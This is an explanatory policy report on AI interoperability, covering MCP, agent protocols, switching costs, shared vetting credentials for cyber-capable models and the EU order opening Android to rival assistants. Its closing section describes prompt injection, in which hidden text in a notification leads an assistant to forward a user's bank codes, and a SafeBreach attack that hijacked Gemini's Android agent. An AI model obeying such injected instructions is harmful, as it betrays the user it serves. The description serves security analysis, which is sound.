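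Both sides also have to read the shared format the same way. Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, call agreement on format "syntactic interoperability" and agreement on meaning "semantic interoperability". Two calendar programs may both accept the date 03/04, but if one reads it as 3 April and the other as 4 March, people will miss meetings. "Regulatory interoperability" is a separate subject. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, use the term for consistency between different bodies' rules.

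### Interoperability, portability, openness and access

A hosted AI assistant that searches a law firm's contracts is interoperable with the firm's document system if the two can connect without custom software. Portability is the ability to move data out, as when the firm takes its saved instructions and past conversations to another assistant. It requires only a single transfer, whereas interoperability usually means a continuing connection.

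Openness, meaning published weights or code, is separate from interoperability. A developer can keep a model closed and still follow every common standard, or publish its weights and use a request format that no other system supports.

A right of access requires a developer to serve a firm that meets stated conditions. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, notes that terms of service can define access to a model, while technical standards can determine which applications work together. A developer can therefore adopt a standard without promising to serve anyone.

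Horizontal interoperability connects rivals, as when customers of two phone companies can call each other. Vertical interoperability connects a platform with the products that run on it or plug into it, as when an AI assistant connects to a document system. Companies tend to welcome vertical interoperability because each connection makes their product more useful. Horizontal interoperability is less attractive to a market leader because customers can leave and still reach those who stay. Some companies have mixed motives, such as the owner of a workplace chat service, who gains when outside assistants can search it but loses if it sells a competing assistant.

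### Request formats

Each request to a hosted model contains the model's name, the conversation so far, some settings and often a list of tools the model may use. Each developer sets its own request format. Many suppliers also accept the format that OpenAI introduced, though OpenAI can change it without asking them. Routing tools handle most of the remaining differences by translating a request into the format the chosen supplier expects. *Up the Stack*, a July 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapur, concludes that these tools have largely removed the friction of moving between APIs.

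Large customers use interoperability to work with more than one model. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that JPMorgan built a portal for more than 200,000 employees that can switch between outside models, and that Goldman Sachs designed its assistant to work with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

Translating a request doesn't make two models behave alike. A prompt that works well with one may work badly with another, so a company has to test again after switching. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) adds that customers can still depend on one supplier if they build a product around one model's features, the amount of text it can take in, or their own fine-tuning. A customer who has fine-tuned a closed model normally can't take the result elsewhere, because the developer keeps the weights.

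### The Model Context Protocol

The main standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024. Without a common standard, connecting ten applications to fifty services takes up to 500 separate connectors, one for each pair, whereas a common standard requires only 60 implementations, one for each application and service.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between three kinds of program. The host is the AI application itself. It runs the conversation, enforces the user's permissions and calls the model. The client is a component inside the host that handles the connection to one outside service. The server is the program at the other end, which offers that service's tools and data. If a lawyer asks the firm's assistant when the contract with a Lisbon caterer ends, a typical exchange goes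 like this:

1. The client requests a list of the document system's tools. The server returns their names, what they do and what inputs they take.
2. The host sends the lawyer's question and the tool descriptions to the model. The model replies with a request to run the contract search on the words "Lisbon caterer".
3. The host checks whether the lawyer has allowed this tool, and may ask for confirmation.
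4. The client sends the search to the server. Labels at the top of the message give the version of the protocol, the type of request and the name of the tool, so the firm's network can block or log the message without reading the rest.
5. The server checks the client's authorisation, runs the search through the document system's own API and returns the contract. If there are two caterers in Lisbon, it can return a question instead. The client then repeats the original request with the lawyer's answer attached.
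6. The host gives the contract to the model, which writes the reply.

The server receives the search words but not the whole conversation, which stays with the host. MCP also leaves the choice of model to the host, so the firm could use a different model in steps 2 and 6 without any change by the document system's maker. If the firm replaces the whole assistant, the new one can connect to the same server.

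MCP's sampling feature lets a server request text from whatever model the host is using. The version released in July 2026 deprecated sampling, though it will keep working for at least a year. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) points server makers to the model developers' own APIs instead. Server makers who need a model will have to choose a supplier or use a routing tool, rather than rely on the customer's choice of model.

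### Who controls MCP

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, which looks after many shared software projects. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) names Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block as the fund's founders, and lists Google, Microsoft and Amazon among its supporters.

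Anthropic's employees still have a good deal of control. Under the Model Context Protocol project's published rules, two lead maintainers can veto any decision and can appoint or remove the core maintainers, who vote on changes to the specification. One lead maintainer, David Soria Parra, represented Anthropic at an Agentic AI Foundation roundtable in April 2026 (*MCP Maintainer Roundtable*, 2026), and the project introduced the other, Den Delimarsky, as an Anthropic employee (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Seats belong to individuals, not companies, so both would keep theirs if they changed jobs. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, though two-thirds of the core maintainers and the Linux Foundation's legal entity must approve them.

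Other companies do have influence. The core maintainers include people from Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google helped found the working group behind the July version's biggest change, which made each request self-contained so that any of a service's machines can answer it. Amazon contributed an extension for long-running tasks.

The licence limits Anthropic's power further, because anyone may use the specification or publish a modified version. If Anthropic's maintainers blocked something that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all wanted, those companies could develop their own version. A small company that disagreed would find this much harder, because few others would adopt its version. Anthropic's control therefore mainly lets it shape or delay new features.

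### What a service chooses to expose

Adoption of MCP has been very fast. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software toolkits. That figure overstates the number of users, because a company's automated systems may download the same toolkit many times.

An MCP server can offer only the functions its operator includes, and most servers are wrappers around an existing API. If the maker of a document system offers a search function but no bulk export, no assistant can use MCP to export a firm's contracts. The maker can also end the connection by raising its prices or closing the API, even if both sides follow the standard.

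*Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) gives several examples of companies restricting outside access to their services. Reddit, Twitter and Meta had closed APIs or put them behind a paywall. The workplace software companies Salesforce, Atlassian and Notion were restricting access by Glean, which searches across such services, while launching competing products. Services also withhold some of their most useful data. Meta's chatbot could draw on a person's Facebook and Instagram history, but outside developers could not get the full profile.

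Moure and colleagues still favour open protocols, and these examples don't show that MCP is useless. Most services want AI applications to connect to them and have good reason to offer a rich set of tools. But services that compete with AI applications, or whose data is especially valuable, are the most likely to limit what they offer.

### Stored memory

An assistant's memory is what it keeps about a user between conversations, such as a preferred writing style or the names of current projects. Memory makes the assistant more useful over time and harder to replace. According to Moure and colleagues, OpenAI's memory feature worked only inside ChatGPT in July 2025, and other developers could not read a user's memories through an API even with the user's consent.

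Moure and colleagues propose keeping memory in a service separate from the assistant, which the user could let any assistant read. MCP servers that do this already existed in 2025, but AI applications did not support them. Each developer decided for itself what to store and what to release.

A common format for memory is harder to design than one for bank transactions, which look much the same at every bank. Memory can include conversations, computer code and guesses about what a user likes. Users can copy the facts they know about as plain text, but the guesses may not transfer. Shared memory would also need fine-grained permissions, so that a restaurant app could see that a user is vegetarian without seeing a medical diagnosis. Moure and colleagues note that such controls were beyond MCP's scope.

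### Links between agents

An agent may need to work with another company's agent. For example, a law firm's agent might ask a caterer's agent to move a booking, and the two might exchange several messages before settling on a date. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) specifies how agents find each other, prove who they are and exchange structured messages. The Linux Foundation now hosts the protocol.

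A2A and MCP began with different purposes but may come to overlap. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity and messaging between agents among the priorities for future versions of MCP. If developers split between the two standards, agents that use different ones will need adapters to communicate. Marro and Torr recommend building such adapters anyway.

This connection is the most horizontal of the four, because it could let one developer's agent hand work to a rival's. But the standards don't oblige anyone to cooperate. The caterer decides which agents may contact its own, and the law firm can't see how the caterer's agent reaches its decisions.

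### What a standard saves a customer

The cost of changing supplier, called a switching cost, lets the current supplier charge more than a rival. Suppose the law firm could buy an equally good assistant from a rival for $100,000 a year, but moving would cost $30,000 once. If the firm considers only the next year's costs, it will stay as long as its current supplier charges less than $130,000.

If a standard halves the switching cost to $15,000, the firm will leave at any price above $115,000, so the maximum premium also halves. A firm that looks three years ahead spreads the switching cost over three years, so the maximum premium is $10,000 a year before the standard and $5,000 after it.

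Interoperability standards can remove only some of the firm's costs. Of the original $30,000, the firm might spend $5,000 on adapting requests, $10,000 on reconnecting tools, and $15,000 on testing and staff training. A common request format and MCP could remove at most the first two costs, and better versions of either standard would do little to reduce the cost of testing and training.

Lower switching costs don't always reduce what customers pay over the whole relationship. A supplier that expects to earn an extra $30,000 from a customer later may offer a discount of up to $30,000 to win that customer. A standard may shrink both the early discount and the later premium. Marro and Torr cite research linking lower switching costs to stronger competition, but acknowledge that some researchers dispute that the link always holds.

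The gain is clearer for new competitors. A newcomer that wants to win 1,000 firms like this one from an established supplier has to offer them about $30 million in savings to cover their switching costs. The standard reduces that to $15 million.

### A customer whom the supplier refuses

The calculation changes if the supplier doesn't want the customer's business. Suppose Claude Mythos Preview would have been worth $500,000 a year to a European bank that could not get it in April 2026, and the best model the bank could buy was worth $200,000. If both cost $100,000, being refused costs the bank $300,000 a year.

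A standard that cut the cost of switching to Mythos from $30,000 to nothing would not help the bank. Even if all the bank's tools supported MCP, Anthropic would still reject its requests. Anthropic could therefore give MCP to a foundation and keep full control over who used Mythos.

Standards can help a customer switch to an alternative when a developer refuses to serve it, as Windsurf had to when Anthropic cut it off. Easier switching makes a cutoff less damaging and the threat of one less effective, as long as another supplier will sell a comparable model. The customer can get the refused model itself only if the developer changes its mind, perhaps because the customer has passed a check the developer accepts, or if a law requires the developer to serve it.

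### AI agents as translators

Marro and Torr argue that AI agents will make systems interoperable whether or not the systems' owners cooperate. An agent can read the documentation of two services, work out that "client" in one means the same as "account holder" in the other, and write a program that converts the data. If a service has no API, the agent can click buttons and fill in forms on its website as a person would. A company would then gain little from refusing to support a standard.

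Agents are becoming good enough at using websites that the obstacles are increasingly legal and commercial. On WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites, the success rate rose from about 9% in 2023 to 72% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78%. But many services forbid automated access, and some detect and block it. The internet company Cloudflare has a tool that leads suspected AI crawlers through pages of nonsense to waste their resources.

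An agent that moves 10,000 contracts and gets 1% of them wrong leaves the firm with 100 bad records and no list of which they are. An agent also has access only to what its user is allowed to see, so it can't reach a service's hidden profile of the user or any model whose developer refuses the user an account.

### Lock-in above the model

Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to respond to easy switching between models by selling products that are harder to leave. They agree that models are now largely interchangeable, which makes it hard to earn a lasting profit from the API alone. A product can build up customer-specific material, such as conversation history, document indexes and custom workflows. Developers can add multiyear contracts and prepaid credits, and staff get used to one product. Google and Microsoft can also bundle an assistant with office software that a company already pays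 for.

Narayanan and Kapur worry most about agents that work like employees, such as Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026. Such an agent could learn how every team in a company works. They argue that unless the company can move that knowledge, it can't get rid of the agent.

The two arguments are mostly about different suppliers, so they conflict less than they seem to. An agent that copies contracts out of an old document system frees the law firm from that system's maker. If the firm then does all its work through the agent, it depends more on the agent's developer. Marro and Torr accept that lock-in could move to the agent layer.

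In the earlier example, suppose that after two years the assistant's notes, the firm's prepaid credits and its staff's habits add $60,000 to the cost of leaving. Even with the standard in place, leaving would cost $75,000, two and a half times what it did at the start. A rival's agent might save the firm $20,000 by copying and converting the notes, but it couldn't recover the credits and could do only a little about the habits.

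There are reasons to doubt Narayanan and Kapur's forecast that lock-in will become this strong. They themselves point out that experienced buyers will demand portability before they sign, and that OpenAI's store for customised chatbots failed to lock customers in. *This is why we can't have nice things* suggests that AI apps may be as easy to leave as the models behind them, because users' habits are still new.

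Large customers can also avoid much of the problem by running the host themselves. JPMorgan's portal lets the bank change models without moving its employees to a new product, and a company that owns the host can also keep the conversation history and permissions. A small law firm is less likely to build its own host, although open-source agents such as Block's goose, another of the Agentic AI Foundation's founding projects, make that easier. Product-level lock-in will probably be strongest for smaller customers who buy a complete assistant from one developer. Narayanan and Kapur want interoperability and portability standards in place before customers are locked in, since a customer can more easily insist on an export function before signing up than after relying on the product for two years.

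## A common standard for vetting users

A common way of vetting users might help a hospital whose application a developer has rejected, whereas a common request format would not. A hospital that passed one check would hold a vetting credential, which is a signed statement that a user has passed a stated check. It could show the credential to every developer, and several could accept it.

No common standard for vetting users appears to exist. OpenAI and Anthropic each run their own checks. The Frontier Model Forum would be an obvious place to agree on a shared standard, but its *Publications* page listed nothing on the subject up to July 2026. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, members have agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, which is different from sharing the results of user checks. The six-company White House accord doesn't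 seem to set a vetting standard either, since the milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* concern auditors, board committees and internal controls.

Proposals for a common standard include *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (Kurz, 2026), which describes tiered, reusable identity checks for people, organisations and machines. The closest thing to such a standard in practice is the American government's list of "trusted partners", which has no published criteria.

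### A hospital and three developers

The hospital, issuer and appeals panel in this example are invented. The technical steps follow the verifiable-credentials standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many of the web's standards. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the basic arrangement, in which the holder keeps signed credentials in a digital wallet and presents them to whoever needs to check them, without a central identity provider.

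Suppose a hospital's security team wants models with relaxed safeguards so that it can test the hospital's own network.

1. The team applies to an issuer, in this case a security-auditing firm that an accreditation body has approved. The issuer confirms that the hospital exists, that the applicants work there, that the hospital controls the network addresses it wants to test, and that the team's accounts are secure.
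2. The issuer writes a credential that states the hospital's name, the check it passed, the permitted addresses, the hospital's public key and an expiry date a year away. It signs this with its own private key. If anyone changes a word, the signature no longer matches.
3. The hospital applies to a developer, which sends back a random number. The hospital's wallet signs the number with the hospital's private key and returns it with the credential. A thief who has copied only the credential can't do this.
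4. The developer finds the issuer's public key in a registry of accredited issuers and checks both signatures and the expiry date. It also downloads the issuer's revocation list. The list covers many thousands of credentials at once, so the issuer doesn't learn which of its customers has applied where.
5. The developer decides whether to give the hospital access.

The hospital repeats the last three steps with two other developers. Two of the three developers give it access. The third accepts that the credential is genuine but says it has no computing capacity to spare.

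| Decision | Who makes it | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing the credential | The accredited issuer | An independent panel |
| Accepting it | Each developer | The developer, unless a law or contract says otherwise |
| Revoking it | The issuer, on its own evidence or a developer's report | The same panel, after an immediate suspension |

*AgentDID* (2026) proposes much the same procedure for AI agents, in which issuers test an agent's claimed abilities before signing. Most of the technology for a user credential therefore exists, but the credential still needs an agreed check and developers willing to rely on that check.

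The hospital may not want to reveal its staff's names, which are in the credential. With a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method described in *AI Identity*, it could prove that it holds a valid credential without showing them. The method can also stop the developers from working out that they are dealing with the same hospital. That would be good for privacy in most settings, but probably a mistake for hacking tools, because a user banned by one developer could start again with another.

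### Whether developers would lose discretion

The argument that a credential would weaken gatekeeping has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Vetting is now duplicated and opaque.
2. If the criteria are public, someone other than the seller can check whether a user meets them.
3. A shared credential makes it cheaper to use a second supplier.
4. Developers therefore lose discretion over who gets access.

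The first premise is mostly true, although OpenAI has published much of its procedure. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no formal programme for Mythos in early June 2026, and that organisations had spent two months lobbying it for access. Lobbying favours applicants who already know somebody at the company.

The second premise holds for some criteria. An outside firm can check who an applicant is, which systems it owns and how it protects its accounts. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests that an independent body could accredit people as qualified cyber experts and revalidate them regularly. But nobody can certify that an employee won't misuse the model next month. Public criteria can also be narrow. If a developer announced that it would admit only organisations whose failure would affect 100 million people, any auditor could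 apply the rule, but a hospital would not qualify.

For the third premise, suppose each application costs the hospital $4,000 in staff time and takes three weeks. Three applications cost $12,000. With a credential, the hospital pays the $4,000 once and perhaps $500 each time it presents the result, or $5,500 in total. An issuer's fee could easily use up the $6,500 saving. The time saved matters more, because a hospital cut off by one developer could be working with another within a day or two.

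The conclusion is too strong, because a developer can accept that a credential is valid and still refuse the user, as the third developer did in the example. It can no longer say it doesn't know who the hospital is, so it has to give another reason or none. This puts some pressure on a developer that cares about its reputation, but only a contract or a law could oblige it to serve every user with a valid credential.

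A credential is most useful when a developer wants more customers than it can vet. It would have done little for the European banks that wanted Mythos Preview in April, since Anthropic wasn't trying to serve everyone who could pass a check. A developer with a more open programme, like OpenAI's, might welcome an outside body to issue credentials, because vetting is slow and earns the developer nothing.

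### Liability, theft and the issuer's power

Developers may also be sued for harm done by a vetted user, such as a hospital employee who uses the model to attack another company, no matter who did the vetting. Suppose a developer makes $20,000 a year from the hospital, and serious misuse would cost the developer $50 million. Admitting the hospital is profitable only if the chance of such misuse is below 1 in 2,500 a year. For a bank that brings in $2 million a year, the limit is 1 in 25. Liability therefore gives developers a reason to turn away small customers even when they are no riskier than large ones. A law could protect developers that rely on a valid credential in good faith, or issuers could share the liability, though issuers would then charge more and reject more applicants.

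A stolen credential is more useful to a thief if every developer accepts it. Access to a second, similar model adds little ability, but the thief can split an attack between developers so that none of them sees enough to become suspicious. Keeping the hospital's private key in a physical device makes theft harder. OpenAI has required something similar of individual members of its vetting programme since September. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* explains that a login credential held in a physical key can't be copied remotely. A physical key doesn't help if the thief is an employee who has it, or controls a computer that is already logged in.

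A shared credential also makes it easier to cut off someone who has stolen it. One revocation can end the thief's access at every developer, if developers check the revocation list often. Today each developer has to discover the theft for itself.

A break-in at the issuer would be much worse, because the attackers could sign credentials for anyone. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, and created hundreds of false certificates. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it soon went bankrupt. Its customers had to replace their certificates quickly. Hospitals would face the same disruption if developers stopped trusting their issuer.

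Even a secure issuer can become a gatekeeper. Suppose every check wrongly rejects 10% of honest applicants and wrongly passes 5% of dishonest ones, and that the errors are independent. If three developers each run their own check, 0.1% of honest applicants fail all three, and 14% of dishonest applicants pass at least one. If the developers share one check, 10% of honest applicants lose access to all three developers, and 5% of dishonest applicants gain access to all three. In reality the errors of separate checks would overlap, so the differences would be smaller, but a shared check still makes appeals much more important.

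If there were several issuers, a hospital rejected by one could apply to another. Dishonest applicants could also look for the most lenient issuer, so the accreditation body would have to inspect issuers and remove careless ones. That body would then hold much of the power that the scheme was meant to take from developers, though it would not be selling models or competing with the applicants.

The demand for credentials might also spread to ordinary users once the system existed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would limit this by tying checks to a model's capability. People could still use basic educational models anonymously, users of stronger models would have to identify themselves, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models.

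### Bargaining with governments

Louise Marie Hurel, writing for RUSI, a British security think tank, gives another reason for a shared standard. Without one, each developer bargains with the government alone while its competitors keep quiet and seek their own deals. If the companies had a common published standard, the government would be asking any company it pressed to depart from a rule they all followed. Hurel thinks this would give developers more political weight to resist the pressure, but doesn't expect it to remove the pressure.

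This is plausible, though a standard doesn't stop competitors from staying quiet. A company that hopes to take a government contract from a rival may still prefer to let the rival fight alone.

Hurel is more interested in common criteria than in a portable credential. She argues that "trusted partner" is a political designation that doesn't specify a level of access. A useful standard would state what a partner may do, for how long and on what evidence. She contrasts the American system, whose threshold is classified, with the EU's AI Office, which can also demand access to models but does so under published legal powers. Hurel concedes that standards bodies are slow, so she proposes agreeing now on minimum disclosures and on public criteria for a trusted designation, and leaving formal standardisation until later.

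A common standard probably wouldn't have prevented the export-control directive of 12 June, which didn't depend on how Anthropic vetted its customers. But it might have reduced the damage. With credentials that stated nationality, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans. The same credentials would also make such orders easier to give, since a government could exclude foreigners without upsetting domestic customers.

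### A federal differential-access programme

Differential access means managing who can use models with strong hacking abilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that programmes run by developers are too narrow and that the American government should lead a wider effort. Developers don't see classified threat intelligence, and federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators appeared to be less involved in the existing programmes.

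Under their proposal, an interagency task force would identify the systems that most need protection. The White House's budget and cyber offices would then negotiate agreements with developers to give priority agencies, contractors and outside organisations continued access to current and future models. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* similarly proposes that trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get new models first.

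Such an agreement could give a hospital a promise of supply, which a credential can't, and the government is a large enough customer to bargain for one. But officials would choose whom to protect mainly on grounds of American national security, so the programme would do little for a hospital in Lyon.

Access may also be the easier part of the problem. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that hospitals run their systems all day and can't install every repair. A model that finds 500 flaws doesn't help much if the hospital can fix only 50, and the hospital still has to know which 50 matter. Mythos also costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt therefore want the agreements to include cheaper models, and they want national laboratories and developers to build tools that suggest other protections when a repair isn't feasible.

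The White House order of 2 June contains a modest version of this idea. It told the Department of Homeland Security to issue guidance within 30 days to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate", but it didn't give a hospital a right to any of them.

### The G7's "trusted partners"

The directive of 12 June came three days before the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met in Evian, France. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that delegates discussed exempting a limited number of trusted partners from the ban on foreign users. They spoke mainly with US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick at the opening dinner. The partners could be countries or companies, an important difference because a company can pass a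 security check, whereas approving a country is a diplomatic decision that would cover careful and careless users alike.

The summit ended without an agreed scheme. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that the leaders' joint statement asked officials and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) adds that the leaders agreed on common standards for assessing AI models. These standards would help countries compare test results but don't determine who may use a model.

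Two weeks later the United States lifted the export controls, which removed the immediate need for an exemption. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, says that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again and that the EU was still negotiating for Mythos. An Emirati official asked for partners to be included so that countries would apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

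In July 2026 two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use new frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One said that future releases to partners would need explicit government approval. A White House official denied this and said that companies decided the timing and scope of their releases.

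The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* later described membership of the trusted-partner programme as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America. The details of the unpublished framework in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) concern the 30-day government review, during which developers must store models securely and log who uses them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it remained unclear how to become a partner and whether foreign governments could qualify. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the companies that have read the rules are mostly large and that the preview largely left out open-source developers.

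A list like this has the main drawback of a shared credential, since one refusal can shut a user out of several developers' models, but it lacks the public criteria, expiry date and appeals panel that would make this tolerable. If the hospital in the example were left off the list, it wouldn't know what to change.

The government has also treated its closest allies inconsistently. It asked developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, then reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Two days after that news, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing models with foreign governments as unresolved.

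In November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Britain and Japan were the only other G7 countries to sign. The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, but VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) mentions no arrangement for access to models.

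## Laws that require dominant firms to interoperate

A company that accepts a vetting credential or supports a common standard can still refuse a customer unless a law forbids it. Under mandated interoperability, the law requires a firm to let rivals' products work with its own. The most detailed AI example so far is a July 2026 European Commission decision ordering Google to let other companies' assistants use Android phone functions that Google had largely reserved for its own assistant, Gemini.

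The case for such a duty has five premises:

1. A firm that controls an interface can shut out rivals that need it.
2. The firm won't open the interface unless somebody makes it.
3. A regulator can specify what the firm must open and check that it has done so.
4. Rivals then enter the market or grow.
5. The benefit to users exceeds any loss of investment and security.

### Control of the phone

An assistant that only answers questions can run as an ordinary app, but one that acts for its user has to wake when called, see the screen, read the calendar, press buttons in other apps and keep working in the background. The phone's operating system controls all of these functions. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the think tank Bruegel, Scott Morton (2026) points out that most people carry only one phone, so a company that can't get access to these functions on that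 phone has no other way to offer them. About 60% of European mobile users have Android devices.

Google disputes that it shuts out rival assistants. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who run Android's security, write in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day. Phone makers also build in assistants from developers they have vetted. Scott Morton accepts that users can install a rival assistant as an ordinary app, but expects few to want one that can't do the most useful things.

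Google seems to be right about chatbots. Its competitors are doing well on its own phones, and the company with the best model keeps changing. The premise is stronger for agents, because Gemini can order a meal in the background and an assistant the user has installed can't.

People have only begun to use such agents, so the worry is mostly a forecast based on what happened in internet search. In 2024 an American court found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, partly by paying Apple to make Google the default search engine. Apple received about 36% of the resulting search revenue. The arrangement deprived rival search engines of the queries they needed to improve. The same could happen with assistants, although OpenAI and Anthropic already have far more users to learn from than a new search engine had.

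### Whether Google would have opened Android anyway

Google, which is owned by Alphabet, has had to comply with the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for very large platforms, since March 2024. More than two years later, the European Commission still found in its *Alphabet specification proceedings* that many key Android features were "almost exclusively available to Gemini", so a general legal duty had evidently not been enough.

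Some of the features are new, and Google may have wanted time to open them safely. It also had a commercial reason to wait, since an assistant that can do more than its rivals attracts users. Companies open interfaces without being legally required to, as the spread of the Model Context Protocol shows, but seldom to a direct competitor.

### What Google has to open

The Digital Markets Act calls the companies it regulates "gatekeepers". The European Commission gives this legal status mainly to very large platforms, whether or not a particular outsider has alternatives to them.

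Article 6(7) of the Act covers operating systems and virtual assistants that the Commission has designated. The gatekeeper must give other companies, free of charge, effective interoperability with the same hardware and software features that its own services use. It may take measures to protect the integrity of its system only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate, and it must justify them.

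This is too general for an engineer to build from, so the Act lets the Commission specify the details. The Commission opened proceedings on 27 January 2026, published draft measures in April and adopted the final decision on 16 July. Such decisions are binding but carry no fine (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). If Google doesn't comply, the Commission can open a separate case, which can lead to fines of up to 10% of global revenue.

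The decision covers 11 features. Google may require certification before an app uses five of them.

| What an assistant needs | Open to any app | Google may require certification |
|---|---|---|
| To be called | Long press of the home button; wake words | |
| To know the context | Live data from the microphone, camera, screen and sensors | Data that apps store on the phone; context-aware intelligence, such as unprompted suggestions |
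| To act | | Tasks that other apps offer to assistants; screen automation; system settings |
| To run well | Google's on-device models; the rival's own on-device models; running in the background | |

Suppose somebody who uses a rival assistant is cooking and wants to order the usual pizza.

1. The user says the assistant's wake word. A low-power chip recognises it even if the display is off. The assistant doesn't need certification for this, but the phone must already have the chip.
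2. The assistant opens the delivery app in a separate virtual window, reads the menu and taps through the order while the user does something else. This is screen automation, so the assistant needs certification or the user's explicit permission to do without it.
3. The assistant asks the user to confirm before it pays. Google may make this a condition of certification.

The delivery company can hide sensitive parts of its app from the assistant. Google must also let certified assistants use Google's own apps, for instance to draft an email in Gmail or add an event to Google Calendar.

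Google must publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. It has four weeks to assess each application. Google must release the features in Android 18, no later than 1 August 2027. It has until 1 August 2028 to let a phone listen for several assistants' wake words at once.

### Who certifies the rivals

The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026) describes the certification rules. A developer can apply to Google or to an outside certifier that Google has approved. Google writes the test, which can check only whether an assistant confirms the user's intention before sensitive or irreversible actions, limits accidental disclosure of data, meets basic standards for app security, and resists attacks that would turn it against its user. Google needs the Commission's agreement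 to add other requirements, can't impose commercial conditions, and must hold Gemini to the same standard.

Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a consistent body of evidence that the assistant's practices can cause severe and immediate harm. It must give the evidence to the Commission and the certifiers, and appeals get an answer within a month. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that the decision doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be, and that Google appoints the body that hears appeals.

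Sources disagree about whether Google can revoke a certification. Wolters Kluwer writes that Google can revoke any certification, but The Hacker News reports that Google must accept an outside certifier's decision and can withdraw only its approval of the certifier. The second account fits Google's own complaint, made by Kleidermacher and Liderman, that outside certifiers could let an app in without any oversight by Google.

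Google must also offer a setting that lets users waive the certification requirement for a particular assistant on a particular phone, and it may not hide this setting among the developer tools.

### How the decision changed after April

The April draft had no restricted features and no certification programme. It allowed checks on apps only by neutral third parties and only in Google's app store. Most deadlines were 1 January 2027, seven months earlier than in the final decision. The draft listed 13 features. Wolters Kluwer counts proactive suggestions as dropped from the final decision, but the Commission's description of that decision includes them under context-aware intelligence.

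The Commission had been stricter with Apple in March 2025, when it specified how iPhones must work with other companies' connected devices. It wrote that a gatekeeper must have no say in which outside companies get interoperability. It also rejected the argument that companies are untrustworthy simply because they are outsiders, since nobody can independently verify such a judgement.

Wolters Kluwer sees a contradiction between the two decisions and thinks the most likely explanation is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than connected devices. That would be reasonable, since an agent can send messages in its user's name or spend the user's money, which a badly made pair of headphones can't do. But the added risk only explains why somebody should check the agents, and the Commission could still have kept the April draft's rule that the checker must be neutral.

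The July decision lets any assistant use the wake word, the home button and the microphone, but requires certification for the rest. The functions that let an assistant act on the user's behalf are among the most valuable, and all of them require passing a test that a competitor writes. Google can no longer refuse an assistant because it competes with Gemini, which is a real loss of discretion, but it can still cause delay. If Google wrongly rejects an assistant after four weeks and the developer wins an appeal a month later, the developer has lost about two months, and the best model often changes within that time.

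### The security reason for certifying

An assistant that reads messages is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the assistant will read. For example, an assistant that can read notifications and send texts might obey a hidden instruction in a message to forward the user's bank codes, even if the user never installed anything malicious.

The security firm SafeBreach used the content of notifications to hijack the agent that Google's Gemini uses to control Android functions, and Google countered the attack in November 2025. The case supports testing assistants before they get such powers. It also shows that an assistant isn't safe just because the same company makes the phone's operating system, so it makes sense that Gemini has to meet the same conditions.

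Kleidermacher and Liderman welcome certification but object to two gaps. Any app can ask for continuous background access to the microphone, camera and screen, which is what spyware makers want. A scammer on the phone can also talk a frightened user through the setting that waives certification.

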